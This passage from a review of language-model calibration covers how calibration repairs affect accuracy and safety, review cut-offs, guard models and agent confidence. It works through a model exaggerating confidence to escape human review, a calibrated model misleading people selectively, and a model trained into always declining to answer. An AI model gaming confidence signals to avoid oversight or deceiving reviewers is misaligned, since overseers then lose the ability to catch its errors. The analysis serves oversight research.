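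OLMo's gain is too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the model's other scores. Under the usual model of pairwise choices, a version that beats the original 62.5 percent of the time should have raised the AlpacaEval score from 24 to about 35 percent, but the score fell to 23. Xiao and colleagues describe the direct comparisons as showing parity, which does not fit the 62.5 percent win rate.

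The third test, UltraFeedback, measures how often a model gives the preferred of two existing responses a higher probability than the rejected one. Fine-tuning raised this share slightly for all four models, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Vicuna's share was only 23 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the test is weak evidence about that model's alignment. The other three models had been through DPO, which trains models on a very similar comparison.

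### What accuracy on the test questions can miss

In the study of CALM, the other retraining method, Jin and colleagues accepted any setting that kept accuracy above 80 percent of its original level. That limit is loose, and Mistral's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by much of what it allowed, dropping 8.2 points after training on general instructions. Across five benchmarks of common sense and school science, the same training lowered the average score by 5.8 points for Llama 3.1 and by 2.1 points for Mistral. The other two models lost almost nothing, and no model lost anything when trained on multiple-choice questions.

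Jin and colleagues' results for label smoothing show how easily a developer could overlook such a loss. On multiple-choice questions like those used for training, the method lowered the ECE of Llama and OLMo to about 0.05, while Llama's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points and OLMo's rose by 2.4. But on the five other benchmarks, accuracy fell by 14.1 points for Llama and 15.5 for OLMo.

The choice of training data may prevent some of this damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored calibration after reinforcement learning by fine-tuning models on their own correct solutions, and found that using the models' own text was critical to maintaining performance. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that calibration training before reinforcement learning improved calibration with five reward methods, without lowering average accuracy.

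Training that penalises wrong answers can also make a model less useful. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a hard puzzle that a model solved in 40.6 percent of its attempts and got wrong in 48.4 percent. After training with a penalty of five for each wrong answer, the model always declined to answer. This was the correct response to its reward, because with that penalty answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 83 percent. But a user who could check the solutions would have been better off with the original model.

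### The missing safety tests

A win rate mostly measures which style of answer a judge prefers, and accuracy measures how often the model still answers correctly. A model could score well on both even if it no longer tended to refuse dangerous requests. No published study appears to have measured refusals, honesty or resistance to misuse before and after a calibration repair.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning on harmless data for other purposes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small tuned models on tasks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice science, then gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful responses generally became more common during the first two passes over the data, then less common. By the end, the two eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at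 the start, but the smallest model was less safe.

The multiple-choice results are the most relevant, because Xiao and colleagues also trained their models to answer with a single letter. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, some models trained this way replied with a single letter even to unsafe prompts. The automatic judge marked many of these replies as unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Xiao and colleagues' models probably avoided this failure, since their win rates on open-ended requests would otherwise have collapsed, but those win rates don't show whether the models still refused unsafe requests.

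*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially weakened the safety of two models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems and found little lasting harm. They also found that conclusions about safety can change with the choice of prompts and judge, which may explain the disagreement.

A developer could fill the gap fairly easily by running the same harmful prompts through the model before and after the repair, along with harmless prompts that look dangerous, to catch needless refusals. Someone should read a sample of the responses, because the automatic judge handled single letters badly. Each prompt also needs several responses, since a refusal that disappears after a repair may have disappeared by chance. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1 matched the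 model's usual decision only 90.3 percent of the time.

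## What calibrated confidence does for human oversight

People cannot check everything a language model produces, so they need a rule for choosing what to check. In selective review, a person checks an answer when the model's confidence falls below a cut-off, and the rest go out unchecked. If the confidence is calibrated, the operator can calculate the best cut-off from the cost of checking and the cost of an error.

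### When an answer is worth checking

Suppose a check costs 1 unit, an undetected error costs $C$, and the reviewer catches every error. An unchecked answer with a chance $p$ of being right costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Checking is cheaper when this amount exceeds 1, which means that a person should check the answer if

$$p<1-\frac{1}{C}.$$

If a missed error is as bad as 5 checks, the cut-off is 0.8. In the 100-answer example, the model gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 answers a confidence of 0.6. A reviewer who trusts these numbers checks only the 40 and misses 15 errors among the other 60, which is as bad as 40 + 15 × 5 = 115 checks. The corrected confidences are 0.75 and 0.25, both below the cut-off, so the reviewer checks all 100 answers and the total falls to 100.

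If an error carries a loss of 3, the confidence cut-off is two thirds. The reviewer then checks the same 40 answers with either set of confidences, so the total loss is 85 both times. The table also includes a kind of error with a smaller loss, and the model that always reports 0.9, which recalibration changes to 0.55.

| Cost of an error | Cut-off | Two levels, raw | Two levels, corrected | Always 0.9, raw | Always 0.9, corrected |
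|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 67.5 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 85 | 85 | 135 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 115 | 100 | 225 | 100 |

Recalibration lowers the total cost only when it moves answers across the cut-off. For the model with two levels of confidence, this happens when an error costs between 1.33 and 2.5 units or between 4 and 10. Resolution determines how much review the confidence can save. When an error costs 3 units, both corrected models are perfectly calibrated, but the one with constant confidence has a total cost of 100 because the reviewer has no reason to check one answer rather than another.

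With calibrated confidence, the formula gives the cut-off for any error cost. Without recalibration, an operator with labelled answers could try several cut-offs and keep the one with the lowest cost, but would have to repeat the search for each use because the best cut-off on the raw scale changes with the cost of an error.

Reviewers miss some errors. If they catch a share $r$, a check prevents an expected loss of only $(1-p)rC$, and the cut-off falls to $1-1/(rC)$. If an error causes a loss of $C=5$ and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors, the cut-off falls from 0.8 to 2/3.

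### Safety classifiers that refer cases to people

Safety classifiers, or guard models, already work in roughly this way. They estimate the probability that a user's request or a model's response is harmful. The operator can let through what looks safe, block what looks harmful and send the rest to a person. Suppose the operator considers missing a harmful response 50 times as bad as having a person check one, and blocking a harmless response 5 times as bad as a check. The operator should then let a response through if its probability of harm is below 0.02, block it if the probability is above 0.8, and send everything in between to a person.

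Such cut-offs require accurate probabilities, which many guard models lack. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. Several were more than 0.9 confident in most of their verdicts. Even the lowest average ECE was 0.144 for requests and 0.114 for responses. WildGuard, the best calibrated on ordinary requests, had an ECE of 0.349 on jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). It still classified those attacks well, so a developer who looked only at its classification score would have missed the poor calibration.

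A temperature fitted on one small benchmark helped little elsewhere. It changed the average ECE on requests by at most 0.022 for any guard, and on responses it worsened the calibration of the guard that had been best calibrated.

Newer guards can do better. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which judges a response in a single step without writing out any reasoning. Its ECE was 0.043, and temperature scaling with a single temperature lowered it to 0.015. The error rate was 17.2 percent across all cases and 5.5 percent on those that remained after the guard referred the half it was least confident about, so the referred half contained about 84 percent of the errors. Na credits this result to calibration, but the guard would have referred the same half before temperature scaling.

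Na compared ResponseGuard with a guard that reasons before its verdict. The reasoning guard put 99.8 percent of its scores at 0 or 1, which leaves almost no room to adjust a threshold. When Na limited it to flagging 1 percent of harmless cases, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful ones.

Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar effect of reasoning in content moderation. On the benchmark that supplied the training examples, their models had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.12 after reinforcement learning with reasoning and 0.04 to 0.05 after supervised training without it. The supervised models were, however, about 1 to 4 points less accurate. On a second benchmark, the ECE rose to 0.12 to 0.20 for the reinforcement learning models and 0.07 to 0.12 for the supervised ones.

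Poor calibration can also send reviewers far more cases than planned. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a request, a conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. They chose a cut-off that sent at most 20 percent of cases in familiar formats to review, then applied it to three benchmarks with new formats. Without calibration training, the guard model referred 58 to 66 percent of cases, about three times the planned maximum. When training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, it referred 22 to 27 percent.

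The calibrated guard made more mistakes on the cases it decided itself, but it decided about twice as many cases. Pham and colleagues do not compare the two versions at the same workload, so their test does not show which is better at finding its own errors. On one benchmark, referring 22 percent of the cases raised the calibrated guard's F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, from 0.65 to only 0.67.

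The reviewer can also be another model. *SafeLens* (2026) describes a video guard in which a fast first stage passes cases below a confidence cut-off to a slower, more deliberate stage. The first stage had an ECE of 0.054. For its verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.031.

### What people do with a stated confidence

A guard model's score can trigger a review automatically, but a person who reads a chatbot's answer has to decide whether to trust it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's own probability.

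When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, which means that much of the information in those probabilities did not reach the participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording from "I am not sure" to "I am sure" and showed each question with a randomly chosen version. They then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because nobody used an assistant whose wording was reliable throughout, the experiment cannot show whether people would learn to depend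 on one.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model 39 percent. In the cost calculation, such reviewers have an $r$ of zero or less, so their checks are never worth paying for. A doubtful answer has to go to someone who knows the subject or can look it up.

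Showing uncertainty directly has had mixed results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often but did not help them detect its errors. A single uncertainty figure for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a model's advice. Disclaimers and highlighted uncertain words reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not help people rely on the advice when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Some participants became more confident after a poor decision.

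### An underconfident teacher

Oversight also depends on how well reviewers judge their own certainty. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on whether people can learn this skill from an AI system. The 300 novice participants estimated the probability that a white blood cell in an image was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

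Participants first judged 100 images and saw the true answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw a neural network's prediction for each; the network was right about 94 percent of the time. In the final test, they saw no predictions and got no feedback, and their chance of a bonus depended on their Brier score.

The researchers showed three groups of 100 people predictions from the same network, displayed differently for each group. One group saw the original probabilities, which understated the network's accuracy. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, more than 80 percent of which were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

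| Display | Reliability term of the display | Participants' reliability term before | Participants' reliability term after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, too cautious | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated | 0.005 | 0.062 | about the same |
| Category only | none | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the group that saw the miscalibrated display became better calibrated. When a typical participant in this group stated 90 percent, the true chance was about two thirds before the display and about three quarters afterwards. The participants had been right about 70 percent of the time and were far too certain. The miscalibrated display was cautious, so it happened to show a level of certainty closer to what their accuracy justified.

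Accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in all three groups, and no group clearly improved more than another in resolution. The participants apparently learned to be less certain in general, in effect applying a recalibration map to their own confidence, but did not learn which cells were difficult.

The result does not support showing reviewers miscalibrated confidence while they work. The researchers tested people after taking the network away, on one task in a single session. They also cite earlier work in which people helped by an AI system made better decisions when it displayed more extreme probabilities. They advise keeping the calibrated probability available and telling users about any version adjusted for teaching.

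### Rare and costly errors

Good average calibration is weak evidence that a model handles the few most important cases well. In *Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (2026), temperature scaling lowered a model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 but did not change any of its predictions, so the model still rated 62 percent of the most severe crashes as less severe than they were. Referring the least confident fifth of the 718 test records to a person improved the results on the rest, but only 16 of the 144 referred records were severe crashes. Weather corrections that look good on average can likewise fail in extreme weather.

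The guard model with a cut-off of 0.02 shows how hard such a failure is to detect. If 2 percent of the responses near the cut-off are harmful, a labelled sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, and the estimated rate will have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. The operator could not reliably tell a true rate of 1 percent, which is safe to let through, from 3 percent, which is not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that models in automated systems can take some actions so rarely that standard calibration measures will not detect them.

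One remedy is to count the dangerous, high-confidence errors separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports how often guard models are wrong with a confidence above 0.9, alongside their ECE. By both measures, some of the strongest classifiers had unreliable confidence. This count matters even more for tuned language models, because Huang and colleagues found that errors at a confidence of 0.95 or above increased after post-training. An operator can also set a stricter cut-off for high-stakes topics and send a random sample of confident answers to reviewers, since otherwise nobody would learn how often the unchecked answers are wrong.

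### Confidence and intentions

Calibration compares a probability with an outcome, and neither shows what a model is trying to achieve. A model can correctly predict, with 95 percent confidence, that a program will run, even if the program does something its user would never have approved.

A calibrated model could also mislead people selectively. Out of 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 50 should be wrong. Those 50 errors might be random, or they might all favour the same product or hide the same kind of fault. The reliability diagram would look the same in both cases, because it shows only what share of answers are wrong at each level of confidence.

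Operators can partly address this by measuring calibration separately on topics where a model might benefit from misleading them, just as separate calibration maps for history and law reveal different accuracies. This works only where someone can establish the right answer, and a model that behaves well on questions people can check may behave differently on others. Guard models do not solve the problem either, because they estimate whether a text is harmful, not why a model wrote it.

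### When training rewards high confidence

A confidence signal may become less informative once training puts pressure on it. Suppose a developer rewards a model with a Brier score for its stated confidence, and also gives a small bonus $b$ whenever an answer avoids review, because review is slow. For an answer with a chance $q$ of being right, claiming the cut-off $t$ instead of $q$ costs the model $(t-q)^2$ in expected score and earns $b$. Exaggeration therefore pays whenever

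$$q>t-\sqrt b.$$

With a cut-off of 0.8 and a bonus of only 0.04, the model does best by reporting 0.8 confidence for every answer whose true chance of being correct is between 0.6 and 0.8. Recalibration could correct the average of these reports but could not recover the differences among the answers' true chances.

No study in this area appears to have trained a model to escape review in this way, and the nearest evidence concerns a side effect of training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to act in simulated environments and to state, at each step, its confidence that the whole task would succeed. Before training, the entropy of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training made the token probabilities far more concentrated, and in two of the three environments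 the AUROC of entropy fell below chance, to 0.40 and 0.43, so low entropy had become a weak sign of failure.

Stated confidence improved over the same training because Hathidara scored it against the final outcome with a proper scoring rule, which removes the incentive to exaggerate. That incentive could return if any other part of the reward depended on stated confidence. A developer could also keep a second signal, such as a hidden-state probe, out of the training objective and watch for growing disagreement between it and stated confidence. But the entropy result shows that a signal can deteriorate even when training does not target it.

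### Tasks with many steps

An AI agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can judge the result, so it has no single answer to score. Even if its confidence at each step is calibrated, that confidence can be much higher than the chance that the whole task succeeds. A task that needs 20 independent steps to succeed, each with a 95 percent chance, succeeds only 36 percent of the time. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the confidences from a whole run to one number, such as the last, the average or the lowest, and compares it with the final outcome. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a map from the token probabilities of the entire run to one calibrated confidence.

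Both approaches are most useful after the run has ended. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five models through long research tasks, most of them on the web. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tracked exceeded 0.60, and combining several did not help.

Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. On one benchmark, the agent dropped its line of search at least once in 87 percent of runs, and did so an average of 8.5 times per run. Confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the outcome if the agent later abandons it. They recommend using the agent's confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to start again. This suits a search for information, but it comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file.

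In live tests on simulated household tasks, Hathidara's training lowered the ECE of the stated confidence from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. It also raised AUROC over the first three steps by 0.05 to 0.10.

The gains in ranking should be interpreted with caution. On recorded runs, the trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.85, while a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. With those two influences removed, the confidence still scored 0.63 to 0.81. In the live tests, the confidence indicated from the first step which tasks the agent was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An operator could therefore use the early confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but it is a weaker guide to when to interrupt an agent already at work.
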